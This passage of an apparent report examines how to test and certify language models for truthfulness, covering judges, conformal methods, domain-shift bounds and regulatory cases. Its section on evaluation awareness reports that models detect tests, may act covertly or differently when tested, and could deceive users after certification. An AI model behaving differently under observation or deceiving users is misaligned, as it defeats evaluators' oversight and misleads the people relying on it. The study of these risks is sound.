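People could instead spend the same time grading answers directly, without a judge. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for when a judge is worth using. By its formula, this judge helps if a quarter of the answers are false, because the variance of the estimate is less than half what the same number of human grades would give alone. If 1% are false, the variance is about 3.5 times that of human grading alone, so the tester would do better without the judge. Lee and colleagues tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers,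 and human grading alone was more precise than any of them.

Prediction-powered inference uses the judge differently. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientific data in general, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies it to model evaluation. The judge grades a large number *U* of answers, and both people and the judge grade a smaller random sample of *L*. Let *J* be 1 if the judge flags an answer and *Z* be 1 if people find it false. The estimate is

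$$\hat e=\frac1L\sum_{\text{sample}}Z+\lambda\left(\frac1U\sum_{\text{rest}}J-\frac1L\sum_{\text{sample}}J\right)$$

where *λ* is a weight that the tester chooses. Suppose people find 12 false answers in a sample of 1,000, a rate of 1.2%. The judge flags 3.3% of that sample but only 2.8% of the other answers, so the sample probably contains more errors than usual. With *λ* = 0.29, the estimate falls from 1.2% to about 1.1%.

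The judge can be badly biased without biasing the estimate, because it makes the same kinds of mistake in the sample as in the rest, so the two terms in brackets cancel on average. A poor judge just adds little precision. With the best *λ* and plenty of judged answers, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the judge's grades and people's. For the judge above, the variance falls by 22% if 1% of answers are false, which is equivalent to people grading about 1,290 answers instead of 1,000. If a quarter are false, it falls by 68%, equivalent to about 3,100 human grades.

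Prediction-powered inference needs a human-graded sample that resembles the rest of the answers. Lee and colleagues point out that it becomes biased if the tester reuses an old sample with a different share of false answers, while the 1978 correction still works as long as *s* and *f* stay the same. But *s* and *f* may differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one sample to correct the scores of several models, and Kim and colleagues' finding that judges favour models from their own developer supports this warning. It is safer to have people grade a new random sample for each model.

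### Choosing the best of many

Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on the same 299 questions and keeps one that produces no errors. If every prompt has a true error rate of 1% and the results are independent, each prompt has a 5% chance of producing no errors, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 64%. Results on the same questions are usually correlated, which lowers the 64% figure but normally leaves it well above 5%.

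The simplest remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and test it on another, for which 299 new questions are enough. If no new questions are available, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of attempts. Each of the 20 prompts may then have only a 0.25% chance of passing by luck, so each needs 597 answers without an error. The Holm-Bonferroni version, which *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) uses to compare results across models, is less strict. It tests the strongest result at 5%/20, the next at 5%/19 and so on, stopping at the first failure.

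Leaderboards have the same problem, because the top model is likely to have been lucky as well as good. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size on 14 benchmarks by repeatedly drawing a smaller set of tasks, picking the winner and comparing its score on that set with its score on the full set. The top scores were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test with 500 tasks, two of 173 models tied for first place at 79.2%, which the correction lowered to 78.3%. That correction is slightly larger than the typical margin by which a new model took the lead on the benchmark in 2025.

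They also checked the method by choosing winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. None of the benchmarks tests truthfulness specifically, but picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates the winner's score on average, whatever the benchmark measures.

### Testing again after an update

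A result applies only to the tested version of the model. If the developer changes the model, a claim that its error rate is below 1% needs another 299 correct answers from the new version. Retesting every update also gives the developer repeated chances to pass by luck. If ten versions each have a true error rate of 1%, the chance that at least one passes a 299-question test is about 40%.

Finding out whether an update made the model worse takes fewer questions if both versions answer the same ones. Suppose the old version made 5 errors in 1,000 and the new one made 12. If the results are treated as two separate tests, the difference isn't significant at the 5% level (*p* = 0.09). But if both versions got the same 4 questions wrong, the new version fixed 1 error and introduced 8. If the update had made no difference, each of those 9 changes would be equally likely to be a fix or a new error,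 and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Miller recommends such paired comparisons because they remove the variation caused by differences in question difficulty.

Companies sometimes change a model without changing its name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that an outsider can often detect this by comparing new answers with stored ones. Using 500 questions, they correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. A hospital that finds a mismatch knows it needs to test the model again, but not whether the new answers are less truthful.

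### Adaptive tests

An adaptive test saves questions by choosing each one in light of the model's earlier answers. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used item response theory, described earlier, to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of each question from the results of 102 models. The test of a new model then has three steps:

1. Estimate the model's ability from its answers so far.
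2. Ask the unused question with the highest information, *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), where *a* is its discrimination and *P* is the model's predicted chance of getting it right.
3. Repeat until the test reaches its planned length.

A question is most informative when *P*, the model's chance of answering it correctly, is 50%. An equally discriminating question with a 99% chance is only about one twenty-fifth as informative, so the test skips it. Using this method on MMLU, Hofmann and colleagues got more consistent scores than they did with fifty times as many randomly chosen questions. The scores also better predicted models' ranks on a related benchmark. However, the study tested models at different stages of pretraining, which differ in ability far more than rival commercial models do.

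These savings are much less useful for a claim about rare errors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed 25-question test of truthfulness in a similar way, and it estimated scores on TruthfulQA with a typical error of 5 percentage points. That error can be small enough to compare models, but it is too large to establish an error rate below 1%. Adaptive selection also lost its advantage as tests grew. With 50 questions, random selection was at least as accurate on five of the study's eight benchmarks.

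The estimate also assumes that the same questions are hard for the new model as for earlier ones. An adaptive test might never include a question about a common drug when testing a strong model, because nearly every strong model so far has given the correct dose. If the new model had learned a wrong dose, its score would not reflect that. A random sample of questions would include such errors in proportion to how often they occur, so the rule of three applies to random samples and not to adaptive ones.

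Testers can partly check this assumption. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calculated how improbable each model's pattern of answers was, given its estimated ability. Failing easy questions while passing hard ones, for example, is improbable. On a benchmark of harmful requests, they told models to be unusually cautious on some questions, and the check flagged at least 80% of these runs, along with 10% of normal ones. But the check can only use questions the model has answered, so a tester would have to include some easy ones that an adaptive test would normally skip.

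A new subject may also have no earlier results to learn from. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that new benchmarks often lack questions of known difficulty, and proposes deciding during the test whether there is enough data to stop. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) addresses models unlike those used for calibration. It finds new questions near the limit of such a model's ability and also gives them to the earlier models. This extends the scale to the new model, but the extra testing reduces the savings.

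## What do results in tested domains show about an untested one?

On their own, results in tested domains put no limit on a model's error rate in an untested one. A model that answered a million medical questions correctly could still be wrong about every point of law. Any guarantee about law needs an assumption that links the two subjects. Assuming that the questions are similar provides almost no guarantee for subjects as different as law and medicine. Treating the tested domains as a sample of all domains provides a stronger guarantee, but it requires at least 19 tested domains, chosen fairly.

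### With no assumptions

Suppose a hospital's model answers at most 1% of medical questions falsely, and 90% of the staff's questions are medical. The other 10% concern employment law, insurance and other subjects that nobody has tested. At worst, the model gets all of those wrong, and its overall error rate is

$$0.9\times0.01+0.1\times1=0.109$$

or 10.9%. Better medical results would hardly help, because even a perfect medical record leaves a limit of 10%. To guarantee an overall rate below 2%, the hospital would have to keep untested subjects to about 1% of all questions, perhaps by blocking the rest. For someone who uses the model only for law, the limit is 100%.

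Nobody expects a model that does well on medical questions to fail every legal question. That expectation rests on other evidence, such as correlations across models between scores in different subjects. Those correlations are much better for predicting which model will do better than for predicting how often a model will err.

### Assuming that the questions are similar

The total variation distance measures how much two sources of questions differ. It is the largest gap between the two sources in the probability of drawing a question from any one set. Suppose 90% of the questions in a medical test concern common illnesses and 10% concern rare diseases, while in use the shares are 60% and 40%. If the mix of questions within each group is the same in the test and in use, the distance is 0.3.

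This distance limits how far the error rate can rise between test and use:

$$\text{err}_{\text{use}}\le\text{err}_{\text{test}}+d+c$$

*d* is the total variation distance, and *c* is how often the same question has different right answers in the two settings. For example, "What does a discharge mean?" has one answer on a hospital ward and another in a bankruptcy court. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) prove a version of this bound for programs that sort inputs into two classes. Their bound uses twice *d*, but *d* is enough, and the argument also works for right and wrong answers.

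If the model gets 1.9% of the test questions wrong and *c* is zero, its error rate in use is at most 31.9%. The bound is this loose because the model could be failing on exactly the questions that are more common in use than in the test.

The bound is useless for law and medicine because words like "plaintiff" and "dosage" make their questions easy to tell apart. Given an equal mix of medical and legal questions, the best possible program would sort a share (1 + *d*)/2 of them correctly, where *d* is the distance between the two domains. If any program can reach 99%, *d* is at least 0.98, so the limit on the error rate is at least 98%. Azizian and colleagues also found that activations inside the models form separate clusters for most tasks. The distance is the same for every model, so the bound adds the same 98 points to the error rate of the best model and the worst.

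A tester also cannot easily show that two domains are close. If one program fails to tell them apart, a better one might succeed. Ben-David and colleagues note that no finite sample gives an accurate estimate of the distance between arbitrary distributions.

They therefore derive a second bound, which counts only the differences that matter to a limited class of classifiers. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

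$$\text{err}_{\text{target}}\le\text{err}_{\text{source}}+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}+\lambda$$

The distance now covers only sets of inputs on which two classifiers in the class $\mathcal H$ disagree, and testers can estimate it from the questions alone, without their answers. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in $\mathcal H$ can achieve across the two domains.

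This works for simple classifiers, such as spam filters. But a class rich enough to describe a language model's behaviour can also tell law from medicine, so the distance between the two domains stays large. λ is also an obstacle, because measuring it requires correct answers from the untested domain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that two target domains may need conflicting rules, in which case no method that learns only from the source domain can guarantee low error in both.

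### Assuming that the test covers every kind of question

A tester gets a much better limit by assuming that no question is more than *M* times as common in use as in the test. Each error then counts at most *M* times as much:

$$\text{err}_{\text{use}}\le M\,\text{err}_{\text{test}}$$

In the medical example, rare diseases are four times as common in use as in the test, so the limit is 4 × 1.9% = 7.6%. The total variation distance gives a looser limit of 31.9%.

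If the tester knows how common each kind of question is, reweighting gives an actual estimate. Each test question gets a weight equal to its frequency in use divided by its frequency in the test:

| | Common illnesses | Rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in the test | 900 | 100 |
| False answers | 9 (1%) | 10 (10%) |
| Share of the test | 90% | 10% |
| Share of use | 60% | 40% |
| Weight | 0.67 | 4 |

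The estimated error rate in use is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%, more than twice the 1.9% measured in the test.

Reweighting costs precision, because much of the estimate now depends on only 100 questions. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size:

$$\hat n=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

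Here the 1,000 questions have an effective sample size of about 500. The standard error rises by more than this reduction alone would cause, from 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points, because most of the errors are on the rare diseases.

The method also assumes that the model is as likely to fail on a given question in use as in the test. This assumption could be wrong if the prompt is different or if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

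Reweighting a test's questions can correct their mix but can't add missing ones. A medical test has no questions on contract law, so *M* is infinite and no weighting of the medical questions will produce an estimate for contracts. With a broad test that included a few legal questions, *M* would be finite, but the estimate for law would depend on those few questions.

In practice the weights are unknown, but a tester can estimate them by training a program to tell test questions from questions in use. If the training set has equal numbers of both, a question that the program rates 98% likely to come from use gets a weight of 0.98/0.02 = 49. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, warn that such estimates are unreliable for something as varied as text and become very unbalanced when the domains differ a lot. So this approach, like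 the total variation bound, gets worse as the domains become easier to tell apart.

### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. The tester fixes an acceptable error rate and adjusts the output until it meets that rate. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply this to long answers by deleting doubtful claims:

1. The model answers *n* questions, and a program splits each answer into separate claims.
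2. The program scores each claim, for example by how many of five other answers to the same question support it.
3. People check the claims. For each question, the tester finds the lowest cutoff that removes every false claim.
4. The tester sorts the *n* cutoffs from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, where *α* is the acceptable error rate.
5. In use, the program deletes every claim that scores below this cutoff.

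With 99 questions and an acceptable error rate of 10%, the tester takes the 90th-lowest cutoff. A new question's cutoff is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the order, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the chosen one. If it is no higher, the shortened answer contains no false claims. This holds for any model and any scoring method, but it requires the questions to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, as when they all come at random from one source.

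Mohri and Hashimoto tried this with GPT-4 on short biographies. Deleting about half the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from less than a third to about 80%. The guarantee still holds if the scoring method is poor, but more true claims are deleted. An answer counts as correct even if all its claims have been deleted.

The guarantee is an average over all questions. If five-sixths of the questions are medical and the rest are legal, a 90% guarantee can hold even when 98% of medical answers but only 50% of legal ones are free of errors. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found a similar gap in biographies written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. With the standard method, reliability varied with how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page.

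One method gives a separate guarantee for each group of questions that the tester names in advance, such as each medical specialty. In a test on biographies, it did this by deleting more claims about little-known people. But the method needs checked answers from each group, so it can't provide a guarantee for a domain that has none.

Even small changes can invalidate a conformal guarantee. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set cutoffs using claims by GPT-4 and applied them to claims by small open models. The share of answers without false claims sometimes fell below the target, most clearly in mathematics. When they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, reliability fell sharply. They restored reliability by including such claims when setting the cutoff, but this left many more answers empty.

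Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, changed only the numerical precision and the temperature, a setting that makes a model's probabilities more or less even. The model and the source of the questions stayed the same. On multiple-choice questions, conformal prediction returns a set of options that should include the right one 90% of the time. For one configuration, averaged over eight small models, the sets included the right answer 90.2% of the time when the tester had calibrated with the same settings. When the tester had calibrated with different settings, the average was 63.9% and the worst case was 50.8%. The drop was smaller for other configurations and datasets, and in some the sets included the right answer more often than necessary.

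Weighting the tested cases to match the new mix can restore the guarantee if the tester knows the right weights. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates this with two groups whose frequencies change, as in the medical example. Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighting on noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, with a target of 90%. After they changed the mix of cases, ordinary conformal intervals contained the right value 82.2% of the time, and weighted ones 90.8%. But they had created the change themselves, so they knew the exact weights.

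For language models, Lin and colleagues estimate the weights from numerical summaries of each question's meaning. They point out that if the domains are far apart, a new question can get so much weight that the "guaranteed" set includes every possible answer. Their method limits that weight, and on MMLU it was more reliable than ordinary conformal prediction when the domains differed substantially. It needs a batch of questions from the new domain, but not the answers.

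Every version of conformal prediction requires some assumptions. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the loss of reliability by a weighted sum of total variation distances, which are close to 1 for domains that are easy to tell apart. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) states that no guarantee can hold for arbitrary new distributions.

Azizian and colleagues tried to keep their probes from accepting more than 30% of wrong answers on a new task. Ordinary conformal prediction brought the average down to 25%, but in the worst fifth of cases the probes still accepted at least 47%.

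### Treating domains as the sample

Instead of comparing questions, a tester can ask how much error rates vary from one domain to the next. Suppose a model's error rates in six domains are 5, 8, 10, 12, 15 and 22%. The average is 12% and the standard deviation *s* is 6.0 points. If the error rates in all domains follow a bell curve and these six are a random sample, a 95% prediction interval for a seventh is

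$$\bar e\pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac1k}=12\pm2.57\times6.0\times\sqrt{1+\frac16}$$

where *k* is the number of tested domains and *t* comes from Student's t-distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. The result runs from below zero to 28.6%, so the seventh domain's error rate could be anywhere from 0 to about 29%. The 95% confidence interval for the average of all domains is much narrower, at about 6% to 18%. A certificate that gave only the second interval would make the model look far more predictable than it is in any one new subject.

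Asking more questions per domain would narrow the range only slightly. If each of the six rates came from 200 questions, the random choice of questions would explain only about a seventh of the variance between them. Unlimited questions would eliminate that share and lower the upper limit from 29% to about 27%. Testing 20 domains instead of six, with the same average and spread, would lower it to about 25%. Most of the remaining width comes from real differences between domains, which more testing would not remove.

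It is also doubtful that error rates follow a bell curve, since they can't fall below zero and often include a few high values. Calculating the same interval on a log-odds scale, which keeps it between 0% and 100%, gives about 2% to 38%. Six results are too few to show which scale is better.

A simpler argument doesn't need the bell curve. If the seven domains are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the worst, so the untested one has a 1 in 7 chance (14%) of being worse than all six tested ones. The tester can therefore say with only 86% confidence that the untested domain's error rate is no higher than 22%. With *k* tested domains the chance is 1/(*k* + 1), so the tester would need 19 to bring it down to 5%. Conformal prediction applies the same reasoning to questions instead of domains.

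Even results from 19 tested domains support a conclusion about only one new domain at a time, and a general-purpose chatbot answers questions in many. If ten of those domains are untested, the chance that at least one of them is worse than all 19 tested ones is 10/29, or 34%.

### Are the tested domains a random sample?

Testers usually choose domains that matter commercially and have reliable answer keys, rather than choosing at random. These domains probably also appear more often in training text, and Smith and colleagues found that models tend to do better on common topics. Models are therefore likely to do worse in untested domains than in tested ones, so intervals calculated as if the two were exchangeable will tend to be too optimistic.

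It is also unclear what counts as one domain. AA-Omniscience divides its six domains into 42 topics, more than twice the 19 required for the argument. But topics within health are probably more like each other than like tax law, so the 42 topics provide less evidence than 42 independent domains would. They could support a claim about another topic of the same kind, but not about a subject unlike any of them.

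A hospital could list every subject its staff might ask about, draw 19 at random and test the model on those. The 1 in 20 chance would then apply to a subject picked at random from the rest, however much the subjects differ. The guarantee would cover only subjects on the list, and each of the 19 would need enough questions to give a useful estimate of the model's error rate.

### When developers improve only what the test covers

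Once a certificate depends on certain domains, developers have a reason to improve those and neglect the rest. Suppose a developer halves the error rate in each of the six domains above and changes nothing elsewhere. The average error rate falls to 6%, the spread halves, and the upper limit of the prediction interval falls from 29% to about 14%, even though error rates in untested domains haven't changed. If untested domains resemble the six before the improvement, about a third of them would exceed the new limit, as two of the six did.

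In Kutasov and colleagues' work on older Claude models, training on cases like those in a test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. A certifier who sees only the test scores can't tell whether such an improvement carries over to other cases. This research concerned ethical conduct, so it is only indirect evidence about factual subjects.

Developers can also exploit the measure. Evans and colleagues give the example of a certifier that measures the share of a model's claims that are false. A model that makes two false claims out of ten has a rate of 20%. Adding 90 obvious truths lowers the rate to 2% without removing either falsehood. They suggest combining several measures. To discourage developers from improving truthfulness only in the tested domains, a certifier could choose new domains at random for each test and announce them only afterwards.

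### When models recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model answers a question the same way in a test as in use. In 2021, Evans and colleagues warned that a system might be truthful during certification and later lie to real people if test conversations differed noticeably from real ones.

Current models can often tell tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the models contain information about whether they are being tested, but it doesn't show that this information affects their answers. Other research suggests that it can. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly.

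Reading what a model writes is an unreliable way to check whether it recognises a test. The same work reports that, when the UK AI Security Institute asked models afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

Most of this evidence concerns safety tests rather than factual questions. Recognising a test can't help a model recall a fact it never learned, such as someone's birthday, so accuracy on recall questions should be affected least. But a model that recognises a test could guess less often or more firmly resist pressure to lie. Its hallucination rate and honesty score would then be better on the test than in ordinary use, and adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

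Evans and colleagues suggest checking real conversations as well, perhaps the first few hundred after release, if users consent. Such a sample covers the subjects people ask about and contains fewer signs of a test. But users may see false answers before the checkers do, and rare subjects remain poorly tested. In the hospital example, 300 randomly chosen answers would include about 30 outside medicine. Even if all 30 were correct, the error rate on those subjects could still be nearly 10%.

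## What claims have been built on narrow truthfulness tests?

Companies have sold AI products by claiming far more reliability than the published evidence supported. One advertised its product's accuracy on academic writing as if it applied to all writing. Others promised that their legal tools would not hallucinate, but published no test results. A scheme that certifies models as truthful could repeat these mistakes on a larger scale. "Truthful AI", the 2021 paper that proposed certification, anticipated some of them.

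### Certification before release, adjudication after it

Evans and colleagues propose two kinds of check. A certification body would test a model before release and approve it only if it met a standard of truthfulness. After release, an adjudication body would examine each statement that people reported as false and decide whether it, or the system as a whole, had fallen short.

The standard would forbid only negligent falsehoods, which are statements that an AI system of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. One way to judge negligence is to test other AI systems in the same situation. Suppose a system that sells hats claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type, UVB. The claim is negligent if nearly all comparable systems would give a more truthful answer or admit ignorance. The standard therefore rises as AI systems improve,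 so a model that passes one year could fail the next.

To measure average performance, certifiers would count negligent falsehoods across a large set of inputs. Averaging accuracy instead could let many half-truths outweigh a clear lie, so Evans and colleagues suggest giving severe falsehoods extra weight. If evaluators score the accuracy of each claim from 0 (obviously false) to 1 (clearly true), its degree of falsehood is

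$$(1-\text{accuracy})^a$$

One obvious lie counts for 1 whether *a* is 1 or 4, but ten half-truths with an accuracy of 0.5 add up to 5 when *a* = 1 and only about 0.6 when *a* = 4.

Any average depends on the inputs tested, and Evans and colleagues insist that these must closely represent real use. They think testers might be able to imitate users in a structured task such as customer service, but would find this difficult for a system that talks about anything. A certificate for one narrow use is therefore easier to justify than a general one. Adjudication partly makes up for unrepresentative tests because it examines real conversations, but it depends on people reporting falsehoods, and a patient given a plausible but wrong dose may never notice the error.

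Certifiers could also search for inputs that make a model produce severe falsehoods. Evans and colleagues concede that no system may pass a test that forbids every such falsehood, since current designs behave erratically on some inputs. They suggest a weaker requirement, that a model never lies to cover up an earlier mistake. Testers would follow each false answer with more questions and check whether the model changes its answer when shown contrary evidence.

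A worst-case search is useful because good average results can hide a strategic lie. A system that gives a 90% probability to each of ten statements, nine true and one false, is perfectly calibrated even if it chose the false one to deceive.

Users also need to know that the model they are using is the one that passed. Evans and colleagues knew of no general technical way to prove this without trusting some of the remote hardware or software. They instead proposed auditing developers occasionally and withdrawing certificates from those who release a different system.

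### Questions that nobody can check

Evaluators cannot confirm the answers to some questions, such as how common life is in the universe. For these, Evans and colleagues would penalise confident claims and allow cautious ones. This becomes harder if a model understands a subject better than its evaluators do, because they would have to either penalise claims that may be true or accept them on trust, which would let the model lie freely.

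Evans and colleagues consider it very unclear whether a model trained to be truthful on checkable questions would also be truthful on uncheckable ones, though this is the simplest outcome to hope for. Benchmark results can't settle the question, because researchers can only score questions whose answers they know, and a model could be truthful in every domain they can score but unreliable on other questions.

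### Could a correct certificate mislead?

Critics of the proposal argue that a truthfulness standard could do harm even if certifiers applied it correctly. A model can mislead people using only true statements. For example, a pharmacy's chatbot could accurately describe the benefits of an expensive drug without mentioning a cheaper one that works as well. If the standard prohibited only false statements, a model trained to increase sales might rely more on omission and suggestion. The certificate would also encourage customers to trust the model, so they could end up worse off than with an uncertified model whose falsehoods were easier to notice.

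Evans and colleagues' proposal includes a partial answer called truthfulness amplification. A user could ask the model whether a day of independent research would change the user's mind, or whether outside auditors would judge the conversation misleading. A model that met the proposal's truthfulness standard could not give a clearly false answer, and a refusal would be suspicious.

The critics reply that most users won't ask such questions consistently. A model with detailed information about its users could also mislead only those who were unlikely to ask. Certifiers could ask the follow-up questions themselves, which would help everyone if the model behaved the same way after certification. The objection is strongest for products designed to persuade, and weaker for something like a hospital's tool for looking up doses, where there is much less reason to mislead users.

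A second criticism is that certifiers can penalise only what they recognise as false. If they share a popular misconception, a model that contradicts it will lose points, so developers will have a reason to train models to agree with the certifiers. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that political interests could take over such bodies. They would allow a model to disagree with the consensus if it expressed suitable uncertainty and made clear that most people think otherwise. A certificate for chemistry would be less vulnerable to political pressure than one for economics, because few people have a political interest in the melting point of a metal.

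### A legal duty to tell the truth

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, are more concerned with subtle errors than with obvious hallucinations. They use the term "careless speech" for plausible, confident answers that contain small inaccuracies, oversimplifications or biased information. Each answer may do little harm, but together they could gradually degrade what a society knows. Tests built from short factual questions would miss much careless speech. Wachter and colleagues also say that training with human feedback favours easily checked facts over questions with several possible right answers.

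Wachter and colleagues searched European Union law for duties to tell the truth and found only limited ones, mostly confined to particular sectors. Some could extend to models built for one purpose. Rules on truthful advertising might cover a model that writes advertisements, and duties in education might cover a teaching chatbot. General-purpose models fit these categories poorly because people use them for many purposes. Wachter and colleagues suggest comparing such models to archives and libraries, which have duties to keep accurate records. The most promising precedent they found was a German case in which the Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions.

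"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" proposes a new legal duty for providers of general-purpose models and of commercial products built on them. Providers would have to reduce careless speech, align their models with reliable sources and draw on a wider range of sources. The duty would cover far more than any existing truthfulness test can measure. A regulator who enforced it through a medical benchmark would be assuming that the results apply to every other subject.

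According to Wachter and colleagues in 2024, the EU's AI Act imposes accuracy duties only on providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in criminal justice, employment or immigration. These duties apply to a language model only if someone uses it in a high-risk setting. Chatbots must also disclose that they are AI, but knowing this doesn't help a user judge whether an answer is true.

Providers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested them. Providers of models that exceed 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations have further duties, including evaluations and tests designed to provoke failures. Wachter and colleagues conclude that none of these rules creates a duty to produce truthful output.

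### A detector tested on academic writing

Ordinary consumer protection law can also apply to claims about accuracy. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Workado, an Arizona company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. The case is a clear example of a company applying a result from one domain to others, though it isn't about a language model's truthfulness, since the tool classified text and did not answer questions.

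Workado advertised that its detector could tell human writing from AI writing with 98.3% accuracy. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway, not Workado, had built and trained the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing, and the company also advertised that the detector could identify text by other models, such as Claude and Bard.

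The students had tested their model on other kinds of writing too, and had published the results:

| Text | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Academic | Accuracy | 98.3% |
| Non-academic | Accuracy (best result) | 74.5% |
| Non-academic, written by AI | Share detected | 53.2% |

The FTC alleges that Workado relied only on the academic result and ran no tests of its own on the text its customers submitted. The students had already measured how well that result carried over.

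The FTC's summary was also imprecise. In its April 2025 announcement, the FTC said the detector was 53% accurate on general-purpose content and compared this to a coin toss. In the complaint, 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the detector caught. If the last two figures in the table come from the same test, and half of its texts were AI-written, the detector also classified about 96% of the human-written texts correctly, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

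The comparison is fairer for a marketer who mainly checks AI-written drafts. On the same assumptions, if 90% of the drafts were AI-written, the detector would classify about 57% of them all correctly. Its accuracy therefore depends on the proportion of AI-written texts as well as the texts' subject.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the final order of August 2025, it may not make claims about the effectiveness of its AI detectors without competent and reliable evidence. The FTC also requires it to keep any documents that explain why its test data are "sufficient and appropriate given the expected use cases". These terms tie the evidence to the intended use but don't set a minimum accuracy. Workado could still truthfully advertise a high score on academic text if it made clear that the score applied only to that kind of text.

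The order binds only Workado and covers only products that detect AI-generated content. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to also require independent testing. The FTC declined, saying the order already required sufficient evidence. Workado can therefore still choose who runs its tests, but it must keep the results, including any that contradict its claims.

### A hallucination rate of one in 100,000

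Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that summarises patients' care. According to Healthcare Dive, a health-industry news site, the company advertised that its software produced "critical" hallucinations less than 0.001% of the time and "severe" ones less than once in 100,000. The two figures are equal, so a hospital would need to know how the company distinguished "critical" from "severe" to learn anything from the second.

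The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, considered Pieces's error-rate figures "likely inaccurate" and reached a settlement with the company in 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its error rate was accurate. The settlement therefore doesn't establish that the figures were wrong, though it raises the question of what evidence could support a rate that low.

A company spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the system picks clinical summaries at random, and a second AI compares them with the medical records and flags any that may contain a severe hallucination. The spokesperson said a doctor then reviews the flagged summaries and corrects any errors.

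Selecting summaries at random from actual use is a strength. The second AI is the weak point, because the doctor can rule out its false alarms but, in the process described, never sees the errors it misses. If a million summaries contain 16 severe hallucinations and the AI flags half of them, the doctor will find 8. The measured rate would then be below the limit of one in 100,000, although the true rate is 1.6 in 100,000.

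Having doctors read a random sample of unflagged summaries would help, but they would need to read about 300,000 and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that at most one in 100,000 has an error. Inserting known errors into some summaries and counting how many the AI catches would take less work, but this test would be valid only if the AI caught inserted errors about as often as natural ones.

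There was no financial penalty. Pieces must now disclose how it defines and calculates any such figures it uses in its marketing, and tell customers about any known harmful uses of its products. This disclosure is valuable because, as the company points out, the industry has no standard way to classify hallucinations in clinical summaries. But Healthcare Dive's account mentions no duty to show that the tested summaries resemble those of the hospital buying the product. A rate measured on general medical wards could understate the rate in an intensive care unit, where records are longer and more complicated.

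### Legal tools sold as free of hallucinations

Makers of legal research tools went further and claimed to have avoided hallucinations altogether. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext said its product, CoCounsel, didn't make up facts. Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content in Westlaw, its legal database.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) found that none of the companies had published clear evidence for these claims. The companies relied heavily on the reputation of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the question.

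The technique works well in many general question-answering tasks, but Magesh and colleagues give several reasons why it might not work as well in law. Common benchmarks ask questions with one clear answer in one document, while a legal answer may depend on many judgments from different years. A document can also contain all the right words but come from the wrong jurisdiction, or state a rule that a later court has rejected. The model must then combine facts and rules from several documents, which is harder than summarising one.

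To test the tools, the researchers wrote over 200 legal questions and registered their plan in advance, so they couldn't adjust the test after seeing the results. They checked every response by hand and counted it as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

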